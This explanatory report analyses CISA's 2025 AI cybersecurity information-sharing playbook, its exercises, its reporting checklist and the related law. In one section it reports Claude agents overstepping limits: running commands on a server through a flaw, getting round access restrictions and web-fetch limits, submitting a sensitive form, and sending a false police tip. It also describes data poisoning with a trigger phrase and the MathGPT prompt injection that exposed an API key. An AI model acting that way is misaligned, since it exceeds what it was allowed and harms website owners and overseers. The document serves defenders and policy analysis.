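# The JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025

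## What is the playbook, and how did two exercises in 2024 produce it?

The JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook is a 33-page guide to sharing information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 14 January 2025 through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the unit in which the agency plans and exchanges information with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. The playbook is voluntary, and CISA (2025) said in its release alert that adopting the processes could help protect organisations from emerging AI threats. The intended readers are companies that develop, sell or use AI. The playbook covers what to share when someone attacks an AI system or finds a flaw in one, and what CISA may do with that information.

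Sharing this kind of information has long been difficult in computer security. A company that finds an intruder on its network could help others avoid a similar intrusion, but telling them may bring embarrassment or a lawsuit, and some of them are its competitors. In 2024, many AI companies were also new to working with the government's cyber defenders, and neither side was sure whom to contact. CISA prepared the playbook during that year and used two exercises simulating an attack to work out what it should include.

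### CISA, JCDC and the channels around them

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and coordinates the protection of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power, water, banking and health care. Its authority for JCDC comes from the defense authorization act for 2021, which set up a joint cyber planning office inside the agency to draw up plans for cyber defense operations for public bodies and private companies. CISA launched JCDC on 5 August 2021.

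CISA's FAQ on JCDC lists service providers, infrastructure operators and cybersecurity companies as participants. The agencies that Congress designated for the planning office also take part, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Participants exchange much of their information over Slack, a workplace chat service, where some channels serve a whole sector and others last only as long as a particular problem. Members do not take part in everything JCDC does. Most planning efforts involve no more than 20 organisations, which join because they have expertise relevant to the risk.

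JCDC.AI, the community within JCDC that deals with the security of AI systems, led the work on the playbook. It brings together AI providers, firms that sell security products for AI, and infrastructure operators. CISA's *2024 JCDC Priorities* include lowering the risk that AI poses to critical infrastructure.

Information that reaches JCDC is often passed on through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). These are member-run bodies, usually one per sector, that collect threat information and share it among that sector's companies. They coordinate through the National Council of ISACs, which has 28 member organisations.

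To control how far a piece of information travels, the sender marks it with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) contains short definitions:

- **TLP:RED** information stays within the exchange in which the sender shared it, unless the sender gives explicit permission.
- **TLP:AMBER** information may go to people who need it inside the recipient's organisation, and to those who depend on the recipient for cybersecurity information. A tighter version, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, confines it to the organisation.
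- **TLP:GREEN** information may go to peers and partner organisations, though not over public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR** information carries no restriction.

The labels have no legal force, but the federal government follows them for information that outsiders share voluntarily, unless they conflict with law or policy. It does so because companies would otherwise have little reason to trust it with sensitive information.

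### What CISA's advisers wanted changed

JCDC had grown quickly, reaching 321 partner organisations by May 2024, with direct representation from 12 critical infrastructure sectors. The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* reports that several unnamed participants had complained to Politico in February that the initiative was hampered by mismanagement, was slow to act on tips and had too few technical experts.

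CISA had meanwhile asked its own Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a panel of outsiders drawn largely from business, to examine the collaborative. The committee's report, *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024), is much gentler than the complaints to Politico. The members praised the near-real-time exchange of intelligence during the response to Russia's war in Ukraine and framed their criticism as recommendations. They wanted JCDC's daily work to focus on actual and potential incidents, with policy questions secondary. They asked JCDC to write clear criteria within 60 days for joining, staying a member and taking part in information sharing. They also wanted better "coordinating structures", meaning above all a roster of partners and their particular skills, so that CISA could find the right people quickly. To test those structures, they recommended that JCDC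 hold an exercise on a chosen issue at least twice a year.

None of the recommendations addresses mismanagement or the shortage of technical staff. But the request for membership criteria is significant because, when JCDC was almost three years old, its advisers thought that neither members nor prospective members could see clearly what membership involved. The emphasis on incidents is also awkward for CISA, since the agency itself says JCDC is not a policy forum.

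The committee passed all three recommendations at its West Point meeting on 5 June 2024, according to the minutes (CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, 2024). The Record reported that CISA's director, Jen Easterly, conceded at the meeting that the government had not always been responsive and transparent or added value in its dealings with companies. She accepted all three recommendations in writing four months later, in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024* (Easterly, 2024). The membership criteria were still unfinished, and she promised them within 60 days of her acceptance. She named a JCDC.AI exercise "in late September" as the next occasion for testing JCDC's coordination, although her memorandum is dated 10 October.

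### The first exercise: a poisoned email filter

The first of the two JCDC.AI exercises took place on 13 June 2024, according to MeriTalk, eight days after the committee's vote. It was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to an invented incident without touching real systems. More than 50 experts met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. In a press release the next day, CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on responding to AI security incidents. The 13 companies CISA named as participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, as well as small AI security specialists such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also sent people.

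Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose the invented incident at the time. Such secrecy is normal, but the agency did post the scenario on its website, and an analyst at WaterISAC, the ISAC for water utilities, pointed members to it in *AI Preparedness/Resilience*.

The fictional victim is an organisation that protects its email with an AI system it has customised. The system is meant to stop phishing messages, which trick employees into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The attackers get past it through data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in a model's training data so that the trained model has a fault the attacker chose. In the scenario, the poisoned system lets through any phishing message that contains a trigger phrase.

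In this type of attack, the attacker usually adds malicious messages to the training set that contain the chosen phrase and are labeled "harmless". The model learns to associate the phrase with that label but still catches ordinary phishing. Routine tests don't reveal the problem because only the attacker knows the phrase, and none of the test messages contain it.

In a second strand of the scenario, attackers release a fake update to an open-source model, one whose files anybody may download and reuse, and the update leaks company data. This is an attack on the AI supply chain, meaning the models, libraries and data that a company takes from others and builds into its own systems. Cisco took part, and its *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* lists attackers' growing interest in open-source models and libraries among the lessons.

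In both strands, the victim sees familiar signs of an attack, with phishing messages reaching employees and data leaving the network, but the causes are less familiar. An incident team that works from habit will look for a stolen password or an unpatched server and may find neither, because the fault lies in a training set or in a file that staff installed in good faith. A prompt warning from the first victim would be most useful in these cases, because other organisations may have trained on the same data or downloaded the same update.

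CISA divided the exercise into three modules and kept some of the government players out of the first two. They joined the third without having heard what had happened. According to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024), this was meant to simulate how companies would work with newcomers after an incident had already occurred. Real cases run much the same way, since a company usually spends some time on a problem before it calls the government, and the officials who then join know only what the company tells them. If all the officials had been in the room from the start, they would have learned the facts by listening, and the exercise could not have shown which facts the companies forgot to share or chose to withhold.

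The discussion questions served the aims set out in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA wanted to learn what information would be useful to share when an incident involves an AI-enabled system, and how companies respond to a multi-stage attack. It also wanted to find weaknesses in industry and government response plans, and to learn what each side needed from the other. If a company could not decide when to call CISA or which details to release, that was a gap the playbook could address.

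Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said the exercise aimed to give new and experienced companies in the field a common vocabulary, according to FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. He told Axios that CISA now had a better idea of whom to contact in the private sector after an AI-related incident, and that the companies had a better idea of whom to contact in government. This is a modest result for four hours of 50 experts' time, but it is close to the roster of partners that the advisory committee had asked for the week before.

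### The second exercise: testing a draft

JCDC held the second exercise in September 2024, before the playbook was published, at the new San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI developers. In June, Romans had told Axios that JCDC hoped to hold it before publication, while Washington Technology had expected it afterward, as a test of the finished playbook. This time the simulated incident took place in financial services. More than 90 experts attended, according to Scale AI's *Scale Hosts JCDC.AI Cyber TTX*, including people from the financial sector, government and the leading AI companies.

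CISA had planned the wider attendance, saying in June that the next exercise would include "AI integrators", the infrastructure companies that build other firms' AI into their own operations. A bank that does this may be the first to notice a model behaving abnormally, but be unable to inspect the model itself. CISA used the September exercise to test a draft of the playbook on both AI developers and integrators.

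The public can learn much less about the second exercise than the first. As of September 2025, CISA had posted only the first exercise's scenario on its exercise page. The page included no findings from either exercise, so readers could not use it to tell which discussion led to which passages of the playbook. Eight months after the playbook was published, the page still described it as forthcoming, under an old title.

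Lucas, who took part in the exercise, wrote about it more frankly in *Thoughts* than the official accounts did. Lucas praised the way CISA ran it and called for more exercises, but doubted that "information sharing" was a precise enough problem to work on. A cloud provider, a seller of security products and the Department of Justice hold different data and face different risks, and members of the same collaborative may be one another's customers, suppliers and competitors. Lucas suggested that companies may already have all the channels they need and stay silent because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. In that case, a guide to the channels would change little unless it also lowered the risk.

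Lucas also asked whether AI security incidents differ enough from other cyber incidents to need separate arrangements. His first impression was that existing fields will absorb AI as a technique and can adapt their procedures to it. The published scenario partly supports his view, since it includes phishing and data theft, which security teams handle every day. It also provides the best argument against his view, because few of those teams would have thought to examine a training set in 2024.

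### Publication

CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 but published it two weeks late. In its press release of 14 January 2025, CISA credited about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and international partners with shaping the text through their contributions at the two exercises. That figure is close to the two exercises' combined attendance, so it may include some people twice. The playbook lists 21 industry partners, two US government partners and two foreign government partners as contributors. It does not list Palantir, which took part in the first exercise.

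Throughout 2024 CISA called the document the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", and a Cisco engineer whom the agency quoted on the day of release still used that name. The final title drops "incident", which suits a guide that also covers vulnerabilities nobody has yet exploited. It also replaces "security" with the narrower "cybersecurity", which fits the playbook's concern with unlawful threats to AI systems and the information on them.

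CISA called the playbook a living document and Easterly promised regular updates, but the Biden administration had six days left, so others would have to make them. According to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025), Easterly said that only a few senior officials were leaving and that most of CISA's 3,400 employees would still be in their jobs the following week. JCDC's staff losses came later. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, told Axios that Scale would keep sharing intelligence with its JCDC partners even if the new leadership dismantled the programme.

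## What does the playbook ask companies to share, and what does it leave out?

The playbook asks companies to share information about AI cybersecurity incidents and about vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, even if no one has. The definition of an incident largely determines which events a company would think to report.

### The definition

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers, or is about to endanger, an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". The definition also covers other systems that the AI system enables or creates, and information stored on any of these systems.

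Computer security conventionally tries to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies a model's files breaches its confidentiality. The attackers who poisoned the email filter in the first exercise compromised its integrity by tampering with what it learned. Someone who floods a chatbot with requests until it stops answering attacks its availability. The danger need only be imminent, so a company that finds poisoned examples in a dataset shortly before training on it already has something to report.

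Taken literally, the phrase "enables or creates" includes every program written by a coding assistant, so an ordinary break-in at an online shop could qualify because an AI model had written the shop's code. The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes some cases, such as attacks on a model by security testers its owner has hired.

CISA used a different definition in the first exercise. It required a disruption serious enough to need intervention and did not mention lawful authority. The final text no longer requires such a disruption, so a failed attack that disrupted nothing can now count. But it adds the words about lawful authority, which make it harder to include an outage caused by the company's own faulty update, even though that outage could have met the exercise's definition.

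*AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the playbook's definition as its working definition for attacks on AI and puts misuse and malfunction in a separate category, "AI-induced incidents" (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The definition may be less well known outside government. In February 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown said in a set of slides that no authoritative government body had defined an AI incident (Mayer Brown, 2026). Strictly, that is compatible with the playbook, because CISA had defined only incidents that involve security, while the firm's idea of an AI incident includes a model whose outputs slowly get worse and an employee who uploads company data to an unapproved tool.

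### What CISA excluded

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), an 11-page fact sheet published with the playbook, places AI safety, fairness and ethics outside the scope. CISA uses "AI safety" to mean risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and says companies should deal with these promptly under their own procedures.

These exclusions are based on the harm an event threatens, while the definition is based on the security property at stake, so one event can meet the definition and also fall under an exclusion. If attackers tamper with a model that sets drug doses, they damage its integrity and endanger patients. The sensible reading is that a hospital would report the tampering through the playbook and handle the danger to patients separately. Consistent with this reading, the reporting checklist includes the category of harm but gives only "financial"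 and "reputational" as examples and doesn't mention injury.

### Two cases at the edge

Two kinds of event show how far the definition extends. The results here are an interpretation of its wording, not rulings by CISA.

An API key is a secret string that lets a customer's software use a model over the internet, with the use billed to the customer. Someone who steals a key can run up a large bill without copying or altering the model, which still works as its developer intended. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes a case in which attackers used stolen credentials to reach cloud-hosted models and built a relay that could give other criminals access. The security company Sysdig estimated that this could cost up to $46,000 a day for a single model.

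Whether the theft meets the definition depends on where the key was and what it gives access to. If the thief took it from the server of an AI application, the theft clearly qualifies, because it breached the confidentiality of information stored on an AI system. If a developer had left the key on an ordinary laptop, the theft alone does not qualify. The incident may still qualify if the thief then uses up the customer's quota, so that the application stops working, or opens private data held with the model. A company would do well to report in either situation, but to apply the definition it has to work out why the incident qualifies.

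In the other case, an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, does something on an outside website that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several such actions by the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to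 remember someone who matched the description.

On a literal reading, the playbook's definition does not cover these events. Nobody had copied Claude, tampered with it or stopped it from working. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the websites were AI systems, or that Claude had enabled or created them. In security, integrity usually means freedom from unauthorised alteration, so an agent that gets around its restrictions without having been altered would not normally count as having lost its integrity. The safety exclusion does not clearly apply either, since a false police tip poses no obvious risk to life or the environment.

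For the owner of the server, someone else's software running commands on it is an ordinary cyber incident, but the owner may never notice it, while the developer has the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An early scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Only a developer could do such a search, so developers are the most valuable source of reports about this kind of event, but the playbook's definition gives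 them no clear reason to file one.

A developer could still report, as a vulnerability, the software flaw that its agent exploited, and CISA accepts information that does not fit its checklist. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, and said that the October cases had minimal real-world impact. That limited impact would also make the cases hard to fit into NIST's newer category, because Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an AI-induced incident requires that the system caused harm.

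### Where a report goes

A company that has something to report can choose between three channels, depending on what it has found.

To report a flaw in a product, a company uses the "Report a Vulnerability" form on CISA's coordinated disclosure page. Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public. The form has a section for evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. To report an incident, the company can use CISA's voluntary incident reporting portal, which sends the report over an encrypted connection. When the playbook came out, details about the AI system went into the portal's free-text boxes. Companies could write whatever they thought relevant, but their reports were harder to compare, because one company might give a model's exact version and another only its brand name.

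The remaining channel is email to JCDC. The playbook asks members who have filed a web form to email a JCDC representative as well, so that JCDC knows about the report. Members can also email the playbook's checklist directly, and organisations outside JCDC can write to its general address.

The fact sheet is less clear about where a working attack on a language model should go. CISA wants companies to submit any unpublished proof of concept (a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited) through the vulnerability form because it is sensitive. But in the checklist, which it encourages members to email, CISA requests the adversarial prompt and the response it produced. With a language model, the prompt is often the proof of concept, because anyone who reads it can paste it into the same product and repeat the attack. A cautious company would send the prompt through the form and mention it in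 the email without quoting it.

### What members share before anything goes wrong

CISA also wants JCDC members to share information when they have no incident to report. The playbook's first table lists seven categories of information to share proactively, including malicious activity a member has observed, suspicious behaviour it cannot yet explain, trends, threat assessments, and publications it has not yet released. For instance, an advance copy of a research paper about a new attack would give other companies time to prepare before attackers could read it.

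CISA asks members to share "early and often" because AI systems are complex and the root cause of a security problem can be hard to find. In one case recorded in ATLAS, researchers at the security firm Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting exposed installations of Ray, an open-source tool for running AI workloads on many machines, for at least seven months. The weakness was listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public register of software flaws, but Ray's maintainers disputed that it was a flaw, so some automated scans did not show it. Users who relied on those scans would have seen no warning, but a report of suspicious activity from another victim could have warned them.

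### The checklist

The playbook's Checklist 2 has nine rows and covers a particular incident or vulnerability. CISA reprinted it in the fact sheet as a tear sheet, which a company can detach and keep with its response plan.

| Row | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether this is an incident, an attempt, suspicious activity or a vulnerability; any CVE number; where the information came from and how certain it is |
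| First detection | How the attacker got in, how the company noticed, times, and traces such as IP addresses |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, flaws the company considers critical, and public proofs of concept |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | Details of the model, its developer, connected agents and platforms, libraries and configuration |
| Affected users or victims | Sector, location, number of users, lost data, severity, and outside systems the model could reach |
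| Broader impacts | Spread through the network, stolen data, and effects on business, suppliers and critical infrastructure |
| Mitigations | What the company has done, including rolling back or updating a model |
| Attribution | Who the attacker may be, with what confidence, and which techniques and tools they used |
| Technical data and analysis | The adversarial prompt and response, similarities to earlier attacks, and changes to files or system settings |

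Much of this would appear on any incident form. The last row covers files removed from the recycle bin, a standard clue when investigating an infected office computer but unlikely to help with a manipulated chatbot.

The most distinctive row, on AI artifacts, has entries for the model's name, version, task, architecture, source and phase of development. Version and source matter because many organisations may run the same model and need to tell whether a warning applies to them. If the fake open-source update in the first exercise had been real, these two entries would have let other users check their copies within minutes.

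The same row covers training data poorly. Its first item mentions information "about the training dataset" but lists only properties of the model, not the dataset's name, its version or where the company got it. The closest request comes two rows later, where "data provenance" appears as an example of a supply chain impact. For the poisoned email filter, the origin of the training data would have been the most useful fact to share, and a hurried employee could complete the row on artifacts without including it.

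CISA was more careful about agents. In the checklist, it asks companies which agentic, copilot or third-party platforms were in use, and which external systems the model may have had direct access to. An attacker can achieve only so much by manipulating a chatbot that can only produce text. If the model can also send email or query a customer database, an attacker who controls its output can do those things too, so analysts can use the list of connections to decide where to look for further damage.

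The playbook is also right to ask for both the prompt and the response, since the response shows whether the model refused and the prompt shows how the attacker obtained a harmful answer. But the checklist does not mention the developer's hidden instructions to the model or the settings that control randomness in its answers. An analyst may need both to reproduce the result, and would have them only if the company included them under "configuration".

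### The completed example: MathGPT

CISA filled in the checklist for a real case to show companies what a finished report looks like. The case, from January 2023, involved MathGPT, a public web application that answered mathematics questions using OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Models of that period were poor at exact calculation but better at writing programs that calculate, so MathGPT had GPT-3 turn each question into Python code, ran the code and displayed the answer.

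The attack was a prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that the model treats as a command. It works because the model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of words, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates commands from text to process.

According to MITRE, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp suspected that MathGPT ran whatever code GPT-3 produced. To test this, Stumpp told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and print "Hello World", which worked. Stumpp then asked for code that would display the server's environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. These included MathGPT's API key for GPT-3, which an attacker could have used to run up charges or exhaust the application's budget. A separate prompt told the model to "compute forever". GPT-3 wrote an infinite loop, the application hung, and its server eventually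 restarted.

Most of these facts fit the checklist. The prompts and the resulting code belong under technical data, the connection between GPT-3 and the Python interpreter under AI artifacts, and the exposed key and the outage under impacts. A reader of such a report at another company could immediately tell whether their own product also ran code written by a model.

CISA's completed version is less helpful than it could have been. It omits the row on system and network vulnerabilities, which is where the main lessons belong. MathGPT ran generated code on a machine that also held an unprotected key. Without either weakness, the same prompts would have done much less harm. The example also omits the remedies MITRE records, which were to filter certain prompts and replace the key. Filtering stops only wordings someone has anticipated, and MITRE doesn't mention any change to running the model's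 code, so a reader of a full report might have asked whether the problem was solved.

Several fields contain the entry "Unknown/Not Willing to Share". This lets a company withhold information without admitting it, which may make some lawyers more comfortable. But the entry combines two cases that call for different responses. CISA could offer to help a victim that doesn't know how an attacker got in, while a victim that knows and won't say has declined to discuss it. The example is also inconsistent, because the sender states that it expects no feedback yet asks the recipients two questions.

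The playbook also appears to be wrong in saying that Streamlit developed MathGPT. Streamlit is a tool for building web applications in Python, and MITRE describes MathGPT as a Streamlit application, at an address on Streamlit's hosting service. MITRE also writes that Stumpp's findings went to "the MathGPT and Streamlit teams", which implies they are separate. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that repeats MITRE's account, names MathGPT as the deployer and leaves the developer blank. CISA seems to have mistaken the maker of the platform for the maker of the application. In a live incident, that error could send an urgent warning to a company that can't fix the application's code.

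### How readers received the checklist

The most detailed published praise comes from Sam Kinch, an adviser at the security company Tanium who had worked for DHS and US Cyber Command. His CyberScoop opinion piece, *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, lists the checklist first among the playbook's notable elements and calls it comprehensive, running from initial detection to technical analysis. Cisco, which helped write the playbook, described it as practical and actionable. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* summarised the playbook's scope and categories without judging them.

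None of the three discusses the omissions in the MathGPT example. Kinch mainly criticizes what happens after a company sends its report. He wrote that DHS had often taken weeks or months to get threat information from companies and local governments to partners such as the FBI and Cyber Command. Attackers can abandon an IP address or reword a prompt much faster than that.

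## What protection and help does a company get in return?

A company that sends CISA a report gets some legal protection for doing so and may also get help. The protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has let lapse twice since CISA published the playbook. The help depends on what CISA decides to do with the report.

### What the 2015 law protects

The playbook summarises the law briefly and cites these protections:

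- Sharing does not waive legal privilege. A company that shows its lawyers' confidential advice to an outsider can normally lose the right to withhold it in court. Under the law, sharing with the federal government does not have that effect, and trade secrets also keep their protection.
- Nobody can obtain the information through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or similar state laws.
- Regulators may not use the information in enforcement actions over a company's lawful activity. They may use it in a limited way when they write rules on the security of information systems.
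- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself, if the company used the process that DHS runs for this purpose or one of two other permitted routes.

The liability protection is narrow. If attackers steal customer records from an AI company, the customers cannot sue it for telling CISA about the theft, but the protection does not stop them from suing over the theft itself.

The law's text on GovInfo also lets companies share information "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a state privacy statute, for example, cannot forbid sharing that the law allows. An antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange information about an attack, but not about prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

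The law protects a company only if it shares information for a cybersecurity purpose and first removes any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. A company that knowingly leaves such information in loses the protection for that act of sharing.

### Which parts of a report qualify

The law covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" such things as a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, malicious scanning of a network, or the harm an incident caused or could cause. A defensive measure is an action, technique or tool that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, but the term excludes breaking into an attacker's computers.

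The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) includes many examples, mostly from ordinary network security. Applying the definitions and those examples to Checklist 2, the playbook's form for incident details, gives roughly these results:

| Item in Checklist 2 | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses, malicious files, how and when the attacker got in | Yes | These are standard examples of indicators |
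| A prompt that made an application reveal a secret key | Yes | It is a method of exploiting a vulnerability |
| Description of stolen data | Yes | The definition names it, though a copy of the data would be another matter |
| Financial loss | Yes | The guidance lists damage and the cost of repairs |
| A prompt filter or other fix | Yes | It is a defensive measure |
| Model name, version and connected tools | Usually | Other users need them to recognise the flaw |
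| Identity of a victim | Sometimes | It may be necessary for warning the victim or preventing further attacks |
| Suspected attacker | Doubtful | The techniques qualify, but a guess about who used them may not be necessary |
| Model architecture and phase of development | Doubtful | They are only background unless the flaw depends on them |
| Reputational harm | Doubtful | "Harm" is a broad word, but Congress had technical data in mind |

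Most doubtful cases depend on whether the information is "necessary" to describe or identify a threat or vulnerability. If a poisoned dataset caused the fault, the dataset's origin identifies the vulnerability, so the law should cover it. If someone stole a model's API key, the origin of its training data would probably be irrelevant. Background information can also qualify when it explains the threat. The guidance allows a company to describe how a system behaved before an attack, so an AI company could share a model's normal answers alongside the manipulated ones.

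Conversation logs are riskier to share. The two departments warn that a whole hard drive, or network logs shared in bulk, may not be covered by the law because much of the content is not an indicator. They also advise extra care with user-written messages, which often contain sensitive details. A chatbot's logs have both problems, so a company would be safer extracting the few exchanges that show the attack than sending a week of transcripts.

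It is also unclear whether the law covers jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give an answer its developer forbids. The law excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service. It does cover vulnerabilities that help someone defeat a security control, but the statute defines a security control as a safeguard for the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A model's refusal to explain how to make a poison protects people rather than the system. A prompt that defeats that refusal may therefore fall outside the law, even though Checklist 2 asks for adversarial prompts without drawing this distinction. The law would be much more likely to cover the same prompt if it also made the model disclose another customer's data.

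The law can also cover events that fall outside the playbook's definition of an incident. If a developer's agent exploited a software flaw, as Claude did, and the developer reported the flaw, the developer would have a good claim to protection, because the law covers vulnerabilities whether or not the affected server is an AI system.

### Does an email to JCDC count?

An email to JCDC appears to count as sharing through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) process. In their guidance, DHS and the Department of Justice treat indicators that a company emails to CISA or enters in a form on CISA's website as part of that process. JCDC is a unit of CISA, and the sender does not have to use any special wording. A company should therefore have liability protection for the qualifying parts of a report sent through any of the playbook's three channels. The guidance does not have the force of law,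 so a court could disagree.

A company that reports to the FBI before CISA does not get liability protection for that report, even if the FBI forwards it to CISA at once. If the company sends the indicator to CISA first, it can then discuss that indicator with the FBI and keep the protection. A company may also go directly to its own federal regulator about a threat.

Legal protection is harder to determine in JCDC's Slack channels because companies, agencies and foreign governments may all take part. The 2015 law protects sharing between private companies, and a Slack message to CISA plausibly counts as "electronic media", which the guidance lists alongside email. But the law does not authorise or protect sharing with foreign governments. Such sharing may still be legal, but a company that posts in a channel with foreign officials should not assume that the law protects sharing with everyone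 who reads the message.

Reporting to JCDC also does not replace any report that the company must make by law. A bank that must notify its regulator still has to do so separately.

### The law's lapses and extensions

The law expired at the end of September 2025, eight months after CISA published the playbook. The lapse lasted until 12 November, when the funding act that ended the government shutdown extended the law to 30 January 2026. The law then lapsed again for a few days, until a spending act signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026.

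Another stopgap then moved the expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that date on 23 November. The law was therefore in force in early December 2026, but due to expire in less than a week.

Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress for a much longer extension, which would keep the liability protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. But *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described a standoff that had already lasted more than a year.

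Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal of the information-sharing law include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul has long criticised CISA's past work on online disinformation. The dispute therefore has little to do with threat indicators, so better evidence that sharing works may not settle it. Experts cited in a report on AI and cybersecurity by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, favoured long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times.

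A lapse does not make sharing illegal, and the statute still protects information that companies shared before it expired. For anything shared afterward, a company's lawyers have to check privacy, antitrust and disclosure risks one at a time under older laws. The antitrust risk is probably the smallest, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The extra review still takes time during an incident. A company that relied on the playbook's summary in October 2025 would have been counting on protections that no longer covered new reports.

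### The council that DHS ended, and its replacement

Companies lost another way to talk to the government in March 2025, when DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). A CISA archive notice cites an executive order of 19 February and a termination notice of 12 March. The council had brought officials together with infrastructure owners and operators in each critical sector. Members could discuss weaknesses in private because DHS had exempted the council from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public.

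JCDC's legal authority comes from the 2021 defense authorization act and did not depend on the council, whose charter renewal notice cites earlier homeland security legislation (Federal Register, 2023). The kind of reports the playbook describes rely on the 2015 law, so companies could still submit them after the council ended. It is less clear whether JCDC ever held group planning meetings under the council's exemption. The damage to JCDC was probably indirect, since many of the infrastructure companies it wanted to reach had lost a regular forum with the government.

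Industry pressed for the old council's replacement to offer the same legal assurances. Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress in January 2026 that the council's liability protections had been critical to open dialogue, CyberScoop reported. Lotto said DHS had told industry the replacement was ready to publish. DHS called talk of an imminent release "premature", and the replacement took almost six more months to come out.

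DHS launched the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience-Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) on 1 July 2026. According to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), there had been no formal framework for more than a year. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI and appoints its members. CyberScoop reports that it has separate councils for recognised infrastructure sectors, cross-sector threats, industries and regions. AI is not a recognised sector, so the cross-sector councils seem the most natural place for AI security. The initial term is two years (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, 2026).

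DHS argues that the new framework will improve on the old one. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, called it a "game changer" and said it would put the right people in the room, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology. The founding notice, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, describes forums for reviewing threats, discussing potential vulnerabilities and forming recommendations. The meetings are closed because members will discuss sensitive information, but CISA must post the agendas.

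Industry's response was more guarded. Jennifer Lyn Walker, who directs infrastructure cyber defense at the water utilities' ISAC, hoped the councils would restore the earlier level of collaboration. But in WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*, she called the start "concerning without the liability protections and the limited terms". HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* says the founding notice also lacks many of the old charter's details on ethics, meetings and record-keeping, which DHS will probably put in later bylaws.

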